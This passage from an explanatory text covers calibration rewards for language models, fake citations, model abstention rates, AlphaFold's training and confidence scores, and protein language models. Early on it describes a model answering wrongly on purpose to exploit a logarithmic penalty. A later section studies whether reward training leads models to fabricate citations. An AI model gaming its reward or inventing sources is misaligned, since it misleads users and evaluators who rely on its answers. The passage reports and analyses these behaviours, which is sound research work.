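| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | −1 |
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 |

Under this reward, a model does best on average by stating its actual chance of being right. If that chance is q and the stated confidence is c, the expected Brier penalty is q(1 − c)² + (1 − q)c². Its slope with respect to c is 2(c − q), so the penalty is smallest when c equals q. The expected reward is then q², which increases with accuracy. A model that guesses a stranger's birthday does best by stating a confidence of about 0.3%, and a reader can then ignore the date.

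A logarithmic penalty would also favour stating confidence honestly, but the penalty has no upper limit. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* warns that a model could therefore score higher by answering wrongly on purpose. For example, a model that had a 50% chance of being right and honestly said so would expect 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 points. It could get 0 by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0%.

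 As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains, the Brier score prevents this because it always stays between 0 and 1.

Damani and colleagues report that ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse, while RLCR improved it and kept accuracy high, including on kinds of questions that were not in the training data.

Che and colleagues recommend a similar reward to keep models from always abstaining. The model answers every question during training, and a separate rule withholds low-confidence answers afterwards. They also recommend giving correctness more weight than the Brier score. RLCR weights the two equally, so when q is close to zero, q² is almost flat and improving accuracy adds little reward.

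With double weight on correctness, Qwen2.5-1.5B was confident enough to answer about 80% of questions, up from 47%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The researchers read the confidence from the model's internal state, so the result may not apply to confidence a model states in words.

### Setting the threshold in the prompt

A user might accept a guess about a film but want 90% confidence about a medicine. Earlier researchers tried to train one model to follow a confidence threshold given in the prompt, but its hallucination rate hardly changed with the threshold. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) attribute this to GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group of answers. In most groups, the answers earned only one or two different rewards, and the division then cancels out the size of the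 penalty for wrong answers.

Their method, RLEC, subtracts the group's mean reward but does not divide by the standard deviation. Without that division, the largest penalties can dominate training, because a wrong answer loses 0.11 points at a threshold of 10% but 9 points at 90%. RLEC therefore multiplies all rewards by (1 − t)ᵇ, where t is the threshold, and gradually raises b from 0 to 1. When b reaches 1, a right answer at a threshold of 90% earns 0.1 and a wrong one −0.9. The expected reward for answering is still positive only above 90% confidence, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not move the threshold.

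On eight sets of questions, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters abstained on about 19% of questions when the prompt set a threshold of 10%, and on about 49% when the threshold was 90%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still below the 90% threshold.

A model with 30 billion parameters came closer, with accuracy over all questions falling short of the requested level by an average of only 0.1 percentage points. But on a checked version of SimpleQA, where it was right only 8.3% of the time when it had to answer, the average shortfall was 36.8 points. If its accuracy had stayed at 8.3% for every threshold, the shortfall would have been 37.5 points. The model abstained more on these questions, but it was hardly any better at choosing which ones to answer. RLCR's shortfall there was about the same, at 36.7 points. Both methods work much better on mathematics,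 where a model can check its reasoning, than on obscure facts such as birthdays.

### Fake citations as a test of the incentive account

If rewards encourage false answers, models should make things up more often when a made-up answer looks better than an honest one. Citations are a good test because a fake reference looks as convincing as a real one to anyone who doesn't check it. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) preregistered predictions, then asked twelve openly available models 900 questions about law, science and medicine. The models were three base models and nine later versions of them from different stages of post-training.

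Asking for at least two citations raised the estimated share of answers with a fabricated citation from 34.2% to 73.7% in the post-trained models but lowered it from 9.0% to 0.8% in the base models, a difference of 47.8 percentage points between the two changes. A prompt that asked for a long answer without mentioning sources led to far fewer fabrications than the request for citations, so length alone does not explain the rise.

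The low rates for base models are not a sign of caution. One base model gave citations in only 5.3% of its answers, compared with 76% for its final post-trained version. A fourth base model, which Naboulsi added later, fabricated more when asked for citations, as the post-trained models did.

Naboulsi had also predicted that post-training would increase fabrication most for real but obscure works, where a model might invent a source. Fabrication on questions about these works rose from 4.8% to 56.7%, but the increase was not significantly steeper than for well-known works. Most of it had already appeared after supervised fine-tuning, which uses no reward. Training examples full of citations could teach a model to invent them, and a model that simply follows instructions will also try to supply two citations when asked for two.

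A program that judged answers only by surface features of their citations chose the post-trained model's answer in 86% of pairs, mainly because it contained more citations. A careless grader would therefore reward fabrication, but the result does not show that any grader did so. Asked whether rewards produce fake citations, Naboulsi answers "possibly, but not proven". According to the study, proof would require changing the reward during training. Wei and colleagues did that for short factual questions, and the number of false answers changed greatly with the reward. Their experiment is therefore stronger evidence that rewards lead models to make things up, though it did not involve citations.

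### Error and abstention rates in leading models

Leading models still guess often when they have to answer from memory. The rates below are calculated from the scores Kalai and colleagues published for SimpleQA, with no scoring rule stated, and the scores Jackson and colleagues published when AA-Omniscience launched in November 2025.

| Test | Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
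| SimpleQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% |
| SimpleQA | GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% |
| SimpleQA | Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% |
| SimpleQA | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% |
| AA-Omniscience | GPT-5 (high setting) | 39% | 49% | 12% |
| AA-Omniscience | Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 22% |

A model that abstains more often is not necessarily more reliable when it answers. Claude Opus 4.5 abstained on a third of the SimpleQA questions, but about 45% of the answers it gave were wrong, almost the same share as for GPT-5.

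The AA-Omniscience benchmark subtracts a point for each wrong answer, and only three leading models scored above zero when it launched. Some models with less knowledge, such as Claude 4.5 Haiku, had low hallucination rates. Jackson and colleagues suggest that such models may work well with search tools, since a model that can detect gaps in its knowledge can search for the missing information.

Newer models have not escaped the trade-off: Claude Mythos 5.1 gave more right answers than its predecessor, but also more wrong ones.

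## How AlphaFold was trained on measured structures

AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program, predicts the shape of every protein it is given and attaches a confidence score to each part of the prediction. DeepMind trained both the predictions and the scores on protein shapes that scientists had measured in laboratories.

### The task and the labels

A protein is a chain of amino acids, or residues, which biologists write as a string with one letter per residue. Most chains fold into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes AlphaFold 2, which takes the string of letters and predicts the position in space of every atom except hydrogen.

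The label for a training example is a measured structure. To get one, scientists often grow crystals of the protein and work out its atoms' positions from how the crystals scatter X-rays, which can take months or years. Since 1971 they have deposited their results in the Protein Data Bank (PDB), a public archive that held about 170,000 structures in 2020. The archive's US operators estimate that replacing a structure would cost about $100,000 on average, or $17 billion for the whole collection. The cost per structure is about 500 times the prize money per question in Humanity's Last Exam, which was $200.

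The labels are also scarce. Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues (2021) report in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* that decades of work had produced measured structures for only 17% of the residues in human proteins. Rothman (2023) writes in *Starting at Go* that DeepMind built on those decades of measurement and on earlier statistical methods.

Jumper and colleagues trained AlphaFold on structures released by 30 April 2018. They grouped similar sequences and sampled each member of a large group less often, so a much-studied family of proteins did not dominate training. In ordinary text, by contrast, a claim that many people repeat counts many times unless developers remove the copies.

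AlphaFold 2 also receives the sequences of related proteins from other organisms, lined up so that corresponding residues share a column. If two residues touch in the folded protein, a change in one often comes with a compensating change in the other, so columns that change together are evidence that their residues are close. Jumper and colleagues found that accuracy fell substantially when there were fewer than about 30 related sequences, and that having more than about 100 improved it little.

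### Scoring a predicted structure

The main part of AlphaFold 2's loss is the frame-aligned point error (FAPE). A protein is the same protein however it is turned, so the program compares the predicted and measured structures from the viewpoint of each residue in turn. *AbGaze* (2026), a paper on antibody design, writes out the formula:

FAPE = average over i and j of min(d_max, |Rᵢᵀ(xⱼ − tᵢ) − Rᵢ*ᵀ(xⱼ* − tᵢ*)|)

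Here xⱼ is the predicted position of atom j, and tᵢ and Rᵢ are the predicted position and orientation of residue i. The stars mark the measured values. The cap, d_max, is 10 ångströms (Å), where one ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre. According to *RumiFold* (2026), which uses the same loss to train a language model to predict protein structures, the cap keeps a few badly misplaced residues from dominating the loss.

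An invented protein has four residues in a straight line, 4 Å apart and all facing the same way, with one atom each. The prediction gets the first three right but bends the chain by 90° at the third, so the fourth sits 4 Å to the side of the third instead of 4 Å beyond it, and faces sideways. The table gives each atom's error in ångströms.

| Seen from | Atom 1 | Atom 2 | Atom 3 | Atom 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
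| Residue 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5.7 |
| Residue 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5.7 |
| Residue 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5.7 |
| Residue 4 | 10 (11.3 before the cap) | 5.7 | 0 | 0 |

The average of the 16 errors is 2.04 Å. If the prediction had bent the chain by only 10°, the average would have been 0.26 Å. A right-or-wrong grader would give both predictions 0, but FAPE is lower for the second, so training can improve a wrong structure a little at a time.

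*Flow Autoencoders are Effective Protein Tokenizers* (2025) notes that FAPE ignores rotations and shifts of the whole protein but penalises mirror images. The penalty matters because living things build proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids. According to *FAFE* (2024), AlphaFold 2 applies FAPE to the complete final structure and to the rougher backbones that the network produces before it.

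### The other parts of the loss

The full loss adds several other predictions to FAPE. The weights below are from the supplement to the AlphaFold 2 paper.

| What the network has to get right | Weight |
|---|---|
| Final structure, all atoms (FAPE) | 0.5 |
| Intermediate backbones and side-chain angles | 0.5 |
| Distances between pairs of residues, sorted into bins | 0.3 |
| Hidden residues in the related sequences | 2.0 |
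| Its own error at each residue | 0.01 |
| Possible bond lengths and no overlapping atoms (fine-tuning only) | 1.0 |
| Which atoms the experiment could locate (fine-tuning only) | 0.01 |

The largest weight belongs to a fill-in-the-blank exercise. The program hides or changes some residues in the related sequences, and the network has to restore them. The loss is cross-entropy, as in pretraining, except that the network sees the letters on both sides of the gap. Jumper and colleagues included this task to make the network learn how related sequences vary together, without telling it which statistics to use. (Other protein models train on sequences alone.)

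The parts of the loss have different scales, so the weight of 2.0 does not make filling blanks the most important task. AlphaFold 2 divides FAPE by 10 Å before weighting it, so the bent chain above would add only 0.5 × 0.204, or about 0.10, to the total. If the network gave a hidden residue a probability of 0.3, that residue would add 2 × 1.20, or 2.4. But much of that 2.4 may be impossible to remove, since several amino acids can often evolve in the same place.

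AlphaFold's losses for binned distances and for predicting its own error are also cross-entropies, so the formula used in pretraining does not by itself make a program unreliable. In both tasks, the label comes from a measurement. A language model that samples a birthday picks one at random from its probabilities and states it as fact, which AlphaFold does not do with distances or errors.

### Training on its own predictions

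Most of the final model's training examples were structures predicted by an earlier model. Jumper and colleagues trained the earlier model mainly on the PDB and used it to predict structures for 355,993 other sequences. They kept the high-confidence predictions, then trained a new model from scratch, drawing 75% of its examples from these predictions and 25% from measured structures. They call this self-distillation.

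The researchers trained a new model on the first model's predictions, but gave it fragments of proteins and fewer related sequences, so it had to reach the same answers from less evidence. Otherwise, it might have learned only to copy the first model. This second round of training considerably improved accuracy, although the same network had already reached high accuracy when trained on measured structures alone.

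The method resembles rejection fine-tuning in language models, but it selects predictions by confidence instead of checking them against an answer key. It works only if high-confidence structures are usually correct, because any that are wrong also become training labels.

### A score for its own error

AlphaFold's confidence score, pLDDT, is a prediction of another score, lDDT, which measures how well a structure reproduces the distances around each residue. In the usual version, a program takes the measured distances from a residue to its neighbours within 15 Å, finds the share that the prediction reproduces to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 Å, and averages the four shares. If a residue has 20 such distances and the prediction gets 8, 12, 16 and 18 of them right at the four tolerances, the shares are 40%, 60%, 80% and 90%, and the lDDT is 67.5.

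During training, the program can calculate the lDDT of every residue because it has both the predicted and the measured structure. A small network attached to AlphaFold 2 learns to predict the lDDT from the main network's internal state. When a biologist later submits a protein whose structure nobody has measured, this prediction, called pLDDT, estimates the lDDT that a comparison with the measured structure would give.

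Each measured structure thus provides labels for confidence as well as for shape, without extra measurements. Researchers have tried confidence rewards based on the same idea in language models, but there the label is usually a single judgment of a whole answer. pLDDT has a separate target at each residue, so AlphaFold can assign high confidence to the core of a protein and low confidence to a loose end.

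### Accuracy on unseen proteins

The main test of AlphaFold 2 was the 14th Critical Assessment of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP14), held between May and July 2020. CASP is a blind contest that uses recently measured structures nobody has yet published. In *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*, Randolph quotes CASP's co-founder John Moult as saying that DeepMind chose protein structure because success or failure would be clear.

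On 87 protein domains (parts of proteins that fold as units), AlphaFold 2's median backbone error was 0.96 Å, compared with 2.8 Å for the next best entry. For scale, a carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide. The errors for all atoms were 1.5 Å and 3.5 Å, respectively. These figures exclude the worst-fitting 5% of residues in each structure. The contest ranked groups by adding up how far each stood above the field, and AlphaFold 2 scored 244.0 compared with the runner-up's 92.1, according to *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates*.

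Jumper and colleagues also tested the program on structures that entered the PDB after the training cut-off. For 3,144 protein chains without a close match in the training data, the median backbone error was 1.46 Å.

The confidence scores were accurate on average. Across 10,795 new chains, the best-fitting line was

actual lDDT = 0.997 × pLDDT − 1.17

so chains with a pLDDT of 90 had an actual score of about 88.6 on average. The correlation was 0.76, which means that pLDDT accounted for about 58% of the variation in accuracy between chains. A group of predictions with the same score is therefore about as good as the score indicates, but a single prediction can be noticeably better or worse.

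All of these chains came from proteins whose structures researchers had measured. Proteins that are hard to measure, often because they have no fixed shape, were mostly missing from both the training data and this test.

### Why measured labels should help

Training on measured structures should produce fewer confident errors than pretraining on text, because PDB entries record experimental results rather than what somebody wrote. FAPE increases with the distance from the measured structure, so small errors are penalized less than large ones. Most proteins have one main shape, so the training data seldom contain the kind of disagreement that makes a perfect text predictor give the wrong answer 40% of the time. AlphaFold also learns to estimate its own error and shows users the estimate.

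Only some of AlphaFold's training labels are measured structures, since self-distillation also uses the model's own predictions as labels. The measured structures are also a selection of the shapes proteins take. Jumper and colleagues write that AlphaFold learns to predict the shape a protein would most probably have in a PDB entry. This is close to how a base model learns to predict text that would probably appear on the web. If scientists have mostly measured a protein while it was attached to another molecule, its most likely PDB structure is the attached one, even if the protein has a different shape on its own.

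AlphaFold 2 uses patterns from its training data to fill in conditions missing from its input, which sometimes helps. For example, certain proteins fold only around a haem group, the iron-containing part of haemoglobin, and AlphaFold 2 can predict their shape correctly even though its input doesn't include the haem. A language model similarly fills in unstated conditions when a question is ambiguous.

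A loss based on distance can barely register an error that changes a molecule's chemistry. If the molecule has the wrong handedness at one point, only a few atoms are slightly out of place. Similarly, one plus or minus sign in the mathematics solution decides the answer but hardly affects the average loss. Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, report errors of handedness in 4.4% of predictions on a test with drug-like molecules. In one prediction, AlphaFold 3 placed a sugar-like molecule in almost the right position but produced its alpha form instead of its beta form.

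AlphaFold's accuracy also depends on the evidence in its input, which has little to do with the loss. A protein's sequence largely determines its shape, and related sequences provide further evidence, whereas a stranger's name contains no evidence about their birthday. No training objective could make a program reliable on a question whose answer is in neither the input nor the training data. AlphaFold is less accurate on proteins with few known relatives, even though the loss was the same for all proteins, which supports this explanation.

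### Invented structure in disordered regions

Some stretches of protein, called intrinsically disordered regions, have no stable shape, so a correct prediction would describe many shapes. AlphaFold 2 usually shows these regions as long, loose ribbons that biologists would not mistake for a folded protein.

AlphaFold 3, which also predicts how proteins combine with DNA, RNA and small molecules, sometimes predicted compact folds for parts of a protein that have no fixed structure. Abramson and colleagues call this hallucination and attribute it to the switch to diffusion. AlphaFold 2 gave one set of coordinates, which the loss compared with the measured ones. For AlphaFold 3, developers added random noise to measured coordinates and trained the network to recover the originals. To make a prediction, the program starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, which produces a sample from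 a distribution of possible structures.

Suppose an atom in a loose region is equally likely to be at each of three points, all 6 Å apart. A program that must give one position, and whose loss is the distance from the true one, does best by choosing the centre, which is 3.5 Å from every point. Choosing one of the points gives an average error of 4 Å. The atom is never at the centre, so the result may look unnatural, which is a useful sign that the position is uncertain. A program that samples will choose one of the three points, and the structure will look normal. This may partly explain why AlphaFold 2's uncertain regions look so different from AlphaFold 3's.

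Sampling also produces structures with realistic bond lengths and angles, even when the network is unsure where a region belongs. Abramson and colleagues could therefore drop the penalties for impossible chemistry that AlphaFold 2 had needed in training. But this realistic detail makes an invented fold convincing, just as a specific date makes a language model's invented birthday convincing.

AlphaFold 3 was trained on the same archive of measured structures as AlphaFold 2 but still invented structures. Training on measurements was not enough to prevent this once the program drew samples from a distribution. The comparison does not isolate the effect of sampling, though, because DeepMind also redesigned much of the network and extended it to other molecules.

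The main remedy was to train AlphaFold 3 on predicted structures as well as measured ones. Abramson and colleagues generated the predictions with AlphaFold-Multimer, an earlier program based on AlphaFold 2. Because that program drew disordered regions as extended loops, AlphaFold 3 learned to do the same. They call this cross-distillation and report that it greatly reduced hallucination. They also had the program rank candidates higher if more of their surface was exposed to water, as disordered regions tend to be.

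Disorder depends on a protein's sequence, so a program can learn from examples which sequences are likely to be disordered. Imitation is therefore a better remedy here than it is for birthdays, where a language model would be copying other people's gaps in knowledge.

The confidence scores also help users spot regions that AlphaFold 3 has invented, which Abramson and colleagues say typically have very low confidence. Training these scores took an extra step, because diffusion training removes noise only once per example and never produces a finished structure. The developers therefore had the program generate complete structures during training, compared them with the measured ones and trained the confidence scores on the differences.

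### Proteins with more than one shape

Low confidence is a less dependable warning of error when AlphaFold predicts a shape that the protein does take, but in a different state. Cereblon, a protein that helps mark other proteins for destruction, is open on its own and closes when certain drug molecules bind to it. AlphaFold 3 predicted the closed shape both with and without those molecules. Running the program repeatedly with different random starting points did not solve the problem in general. Abramson and colleagues say the resulting samples do not approximate the range of shapes a protein takes in solution.

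Fold-switching proteins are an extreme case because they can change from one stable fold to another. Lauren Porter's team at the US National Library of Medicine generated more than 500,000 structures for 99 of them, using all versions of AlphaFold 2, the AlphaFold 3 server and two methods designed to produce alternative shapes. The team counted a protein as a success only if the predictions included both of its known folds. Chemistry World reported that AlphaFold succeeded for 32 of the 92 proteins that were probably in its training data. It succeeded for only one of the seven that probably were not, and that protein had a fold-switching relative in the training data.

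Porter's team concluded that AlphaFold relied more on memorized structures than on inferring possible shapes from related sequences. Seven proteins are too few to show that the program does worse outside its training data, since a success rate of one in seven is not reliably different from 32 in 92. The stronger evidence is that it missed one of the two folds for 60 of the 92 proteins whose structures were probably in its training data. Measurements of both folds were available, but training a program to produce the most likely structure does little to make it produce the other one.

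A protein that switches between two folds is like a question that 60% of writers answer one way and 40% another, except that both answers are right. AlphaFold's confidence score, pLDDT, is trained to predict agreement with a measured structure, so a high score can indicate that a fold is accurate but not that it is the only one. Known fold-switching proteins are rare, so the assumption of a single main shape still holds for most predictions of a protein's overall fold. It is much weaker for the smaller movements that many proteins rely on to function.

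AlphaFold failed in a different way when researchers deliberately changed a protein's chemistry. In 2025, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill took a protein that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells, and replaced the residues that hold ATP in place with glycine, the smallest amino acid. AlphaFold 3 still put ATP in the same pocket, although little was left there to hold it. The prediction matched the many known structures of similar proteins better than the physics of the altered one. A structure predictor can be accurate on familiar cases without having learned the forces involved, just as the orbit model predicted planets' positions without Newton's law.

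Randolph reported in August 2026 that DeepMind had dissolved its dedicated AlphaFold team, though the public database and prediction server remain available. Moult, who said in 2020 that AlphaFold had "largely solved" structure prediction, told Randolph that some problems are not fully solved, including predicting changing shapes and how molecules bind.

### Making the errors manageable

AlphaFold is useful despite these errors. To explain why, the philosopher Charles Rathkopf argues in *From Hallucination to Reliability* (2026) that scientists should ask whether the whole workflow around a generative model is reliable, rather than whether the model is reliable by itself. He defines a hallucination as an output that misrepresents the thing under study, was not a deliberate simplification, and came from the model's own generation rather than from errors in its data. A compact fold predicted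 in a disordered region meets all three conditions.

Rathkopf argues that such errors are unavoidable because there are far more possibilities than training examples. A chain of 100 amino acids can have about 10¹³⁰ sequences, so any model that generalises must often work where it has little data. Rathkopf's argument is about the number of possible outputs, while these sequences are AlphaFold's inputs, but the point about sparse data still applies. Developers also can't trace the errors to a particular faulty step inside the network, so they can't simply repair them one by one.

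AlphaFold 3 may still generate false structures, but existing knowledge of proteins helps prevent some of these errors and flag others, so fewer mislead users. Cross-distillation helps with prevention. To flag the remaining errors, AlphaFold 3 generates several candidate structures and ranks them by predicted accuracy, with a penalty for overlapping atoms and a bonus for exposed surface. The user then receives the top candidate with a confidence score (pLDDT) for each atom, and can rely on the confident parts and ignore the rest.

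A 2025 version of Rathkopf's paper described two of these mechanisms less accurately. It described pLDDT as a measure of agreement between samples, but both AlphaFold papers describe it as a learned prediction of the error against measured structures. Such a prediction is a stronger safeguard than agreement, because a program can produce the same wrong structure every time, as AlphaFold 3 does with cereblon. The 2025 version also said that DeepMind had trained AlphaFold 3 with penalties for physical violations. DeepMind used these penalties when fine-tuning AlphaFold 2, but Abramson and colleagues removed them from AlphaFold 3's training and penalised overlapping atoms only when ranking candidates. The 2026 version of Rathkopf's paper corrects both points.

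A training penalty would change what the generator produces, whereas ranking can only choose among existing candidates. If every candidate has the same fault, the chosen one will have it too. Abramson and colleagues found that ranking made overlaps less common but did not eliminate them, and in some large complexes whole chains still lay on top of each other.

Rathkopf also cites evidence that ranking yields better structures when there are more candidates. For complexes of antibodies and their targets, the gain was large and continued up to 1,000 random starting points. But Abramson and colleagues did not generally see such a large improvement for other kinds of molecule, so more candidates will not make up for every weakness in the generator.

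Rathkopf considers an objection, drawn from the philosopher Eamon Duede, that none of this machinery justifies belief in a prediction. On this view, AlphaFold suggests hypotheses that scientists should believe only after an experiment. Rathkopf replies that discovery and justification are hard to separate in practice, because researchers already use a program's track record and known limits to decide which outputs deserve further work. This reply is reasonable for a confident prediction of a common type of protein, but an experiment is still necessary when a drug depends on which of two shapes a protein takes.

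The philosopher Ramón Alvarado objects that rigorous science requires knowing how and why a method fails, which an opaque neural network does not provide. Rathkopf answers that it is enough to know the conditions in which errors occur and to have independent knowledge for catching them. Biologists have this for disordered regions, because they knew much about disorder before AlphaFold existed. They have less of it for a protein whose second shape nobody has measured. The closed form of cereblon has no overlapping atoms and no invented fold, so a biologist who did not already know about the open form would see no sign in the structure that it was missing. Rathkopf accepts a limit of this kind, and says it may be impossible to build a reliable workflow around a generative model where scientists lack mature knowledge of what they are modelling.

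## Protein models trained on sequences and on structures

Protein sequences are plentiful because a program can derive them from DNA, while measured structures are scarce and expensive. Researchers have trained models on each, so we can compare the two kinds of objective within one subject.

### Filling in hidden amino acids

A protein language model learns from sequences alone. Some, such as ProGen3, read a protein from left to right and predict the next amino acid. Others, such as Meta's ESM-2, predict hidden amino acids from those on both sides. Both kinds minimise a cross-entropy loss that has no term for the protein's shape.

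A model trained only on sequences can still learn about shape. Suppose positions 12 and 47 touch in a family of proteins. Half of the family has a positively charged lysine at 12 and a negatively charged glutamate at 47, and the other half has the reverse. Either arrangement holds together, whereas two lysines would repel each other. A model that ignores position 12 can do no better than give lysine and glutamate a probability of 0.5 each at position 47, which is a surprisal of 1 bit, while a model that has learned the pairing has a surprisal of zero.

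Roshan Rao and colleagues showed in *Transformer protein language models are unsupervised structure learners* (2021) that a simple formula, fitted to as few as 20 measured structures, could turn a model's internal weights into a map of which residues touch. Zeming Lin and colleagues at Meta applied the method to ESM-2 in *Evolutionary-scale prediction of atomic-level protein structure with a language model* (2023). For a protein of L residues, they considered pairs far apart in the sequence, took the L pairs predicted most likely to touch, and counted how many actually did. The share that touched rose from about 16% for a model with 8 million parameters to about 54% for one with 15 billion.

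The protein models therefore represented more of the structure as they got better at prediction, since an amino acid is often hard to predict without its partner. This did not happen with the orbit model, which could continue an ellipse without representing any forces.

ESM-2 may have learned less about protein folding than its contact predictions suggest. In *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs* (2024), Zhidian Zhang and colleagues hid most of a protein's sequence and gradually revealed the amino acids around two segments that touch in the folded protein. ESM-2 often predicted the contact once enough of the nearby amino acids were visible, even with much of the sequence still hidden. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the model stores pairs of short patterns that evolve together, rather than computing how the chain folds.

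### What ESMFold gained from structures

ESMFold adds a network trained on protein structures to the language model ESM-2. The Meta team left ESM-2 unchanged and trained the new network on about 325,000 measured protein chains and 12 million structures predicted by AlphaFold 2. Like AlphaFold 2, ESMFold outputs atomic positions and a confidence score. ESMFold does not need an alignment of related sequences for each prediction, as *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes.

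Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) examined how the added network works by copying internal values from its prediction for one protein into its prediction for another. The first protein folds into a hairpin, in which the chain doubles back on itself, and the second folds into a helix. In the network's early blocks, copying the values for individual residues could make the network predict a hairpin for the second protein. In later blocks, only copying the values for pairs of residues had this effect. They found the same two stages in OpenFold, an open reproduction of AlphaFold 2, and in Boltz-1, so the stages do not depend on a protein language model.

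To isolate the contribution of sequence training, the Meta team also attached a small structure-trained network to versions of ESM-2 of different sizes. They measured accuracy by TM-score, which runs from 0 to 1 and usually exceeds 0.5 when the overall fold is right. On CAMEO, an ongoing test that uses newly released structures, the average score rose from 0.48 with the smallest language model to 0.72 with the largest. The structural training was the same each time, so the improvement came from the language model.

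The full ESMFold did better still, but it remained behind AlphaFold 2.

| Program | Input | TM-score on CAMEO | TM-score on CASP14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | Sequence and its relatives | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| ESMFold | Sequence alone | 0.83 | 0.68 |

When AlphaFold 2 received only a single sequence, its accuracy fell well below ESMFold's. Pretraining on sequences can thus replace some of the evidence that AlphaFold 2 gets from an alignment.

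ESMFold does not search for a protein's relatives, but it still depends on them, because ESM-2 learned from relatives during training and had little to learn from in sparse families. ESMFold came close to AlphaFold 2 mainly on proteins whose amino acids ESM-2 predicted well, and it did much worse on the harder CASP14 set. Other evidence is more favourable to language models. In *Single-sequence protein structure prediction using a language model and deep learning* (2022), Ratul Chowdhury and colleagues reported that their program, RGN2, outperformed AlphaFold 2 on proteins with no known relatives. AlphaFold 2 loses its main advantage on such proteins because an alignment is of little use for them.

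The gap between ESMFold and AlphaFold 2 can't show which objective is better, because both programs were trained on both. AlphaFold 2 was also trained to fill in hidden amino acids, and ESMFold learned from measured structures and from structures predicted by AlphaFold 2. The programs also differ in size, design and input. The experiment with different sizes of ESM-2 is more informative because it changed only the language model, but even there, structural training was needed to turn what the model had learned into atomic positions.

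ESMFold's successor, ESMFold2, builds on the protein language model ESM Cambrian, again without changing it. According to Neurohive's *ESM Cambrian*, simple classifiers predict protein structure best from that model's last layers and function best from layers about three-quarters of the way through. Tamarind Bio's *The Open Models that Outperform AlphaFold3*, whose author was initially sceptical, reports that ESMFold2 beat AlphaFold 3 in the company's own tests. Callaway and Naddaf (2026), in *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts*, describe an open atlas of proteins that its developers generated with ESMFold2.

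### Next amino acids in general language models

Until 2026, general language models seemed to know about proteins mainly from what people had written about them. That November, *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale* (Tu, 2026) tested whether they had also learned from the sequences themselves. Tu chose 668 bacterial and archaeal proteins from 167 families of unknown function. None of the families had a solved structure or more than three papers. Famous proteins could not settle the question because their sequences appear in many papers.

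Tu cut each protein at five points, asked Claude Fable 5.2 for the next ten amino acids and scored the first. He then repeated the test on a copy of each protein with its amino acids in random order. The model was right 54% of the time on the real proteins and 9% on the shuffled ones. A model could get close to 9% by always guessing leucine, the most common amino acid. The gap of 45 percentage points must come from the order of the amino acids.

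The table gives this gap for some of the general models and for protein language models that received the same input.

| Model | Kind | Real minus shuffled (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | General | 45.1 |
| ProGen3-3B | Protein | 32.5 |
| ProtGPT3-10B | Protein | 27.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | General | 27.4 |
| ESM C 600M | Protein | 13.0 |
| ESM-2 650M | Protein | 7.0 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | General | 2.4 |
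| Gemini 4 Carbon | General | 0.9 |

Fable 5.2 beat every open protein language model that Tu ran. The comparison put ESM-2 at a disadvantage because it normally uses the sequence on both sides of a gap, but it scored only 34.6 points even when given both sides.

Two further results support Tu's conclusion that Anthropic trained the newer Claude models on large numbers of protein sequences. These models did better on protein families with more known members, as protein language models do. The ability also grew over successive models, from about 2 points or less in Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 to 9 points in Opus 4.7 and 27 in Opus 5.5. GPT, Gemini and seven open-weight models stayed near zero, even when some of them only had to continue a raw sequence file.

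Tu and Leo Tianlai Chen also tested 56 proteins that first became public in August 2026, after the models' training cutoff. None shared 50% or more of its amino acids with an earlier relative, and the latest Claude models still predicted them. The models could not have memorised these sequences or close copies, so the result shows that they generalise beyond the sequences they have seen. It does not show that they can predict an entirely new kind of protein, because they could still have learned from distant relatives. Proteins often keep the same fold when far fewer than half of their amino acids match.

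### From sequences to shapes

Predicting the next amino acid and predicting a structure are different tasks. In *General-purpose language models are neurosymbolic reasoners able to annotate proteins from sequence*, Mungall and Joachimiak (2026) asked general models about the shapes of proteins whose structures had entered the Protein Data Bank since August 2026. Twelve of these proteins shared less than 30% of their amino acids with any protein whose structure was released before June.

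The models had to label each residue as part of a helix, a strand or neither, then identify pairs of residues that touch despite being far apart in the sequence. They received no related sequences.

| Model | Residues labelled correctly | Named pairs that touch |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 76% | 37% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 73% | 19% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 69% | 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54% | 8% |
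| Simple baseline | 57% | 2% |

The baseline for labels is the best score from giving every residue the same label, and the baseline for pairs is chance. The three newer models scored well above both. They did only somewhat better on proteins with many earlier matches, where they labelled 78–82% of residues correctly and 31–48% of the pairs they named were touching. This is evidence against simple copying of a known structure, although twelve proteins are too few to rank the models. The researchers also could not rule out that some calls to the two newer Claude models included extra context or tools.

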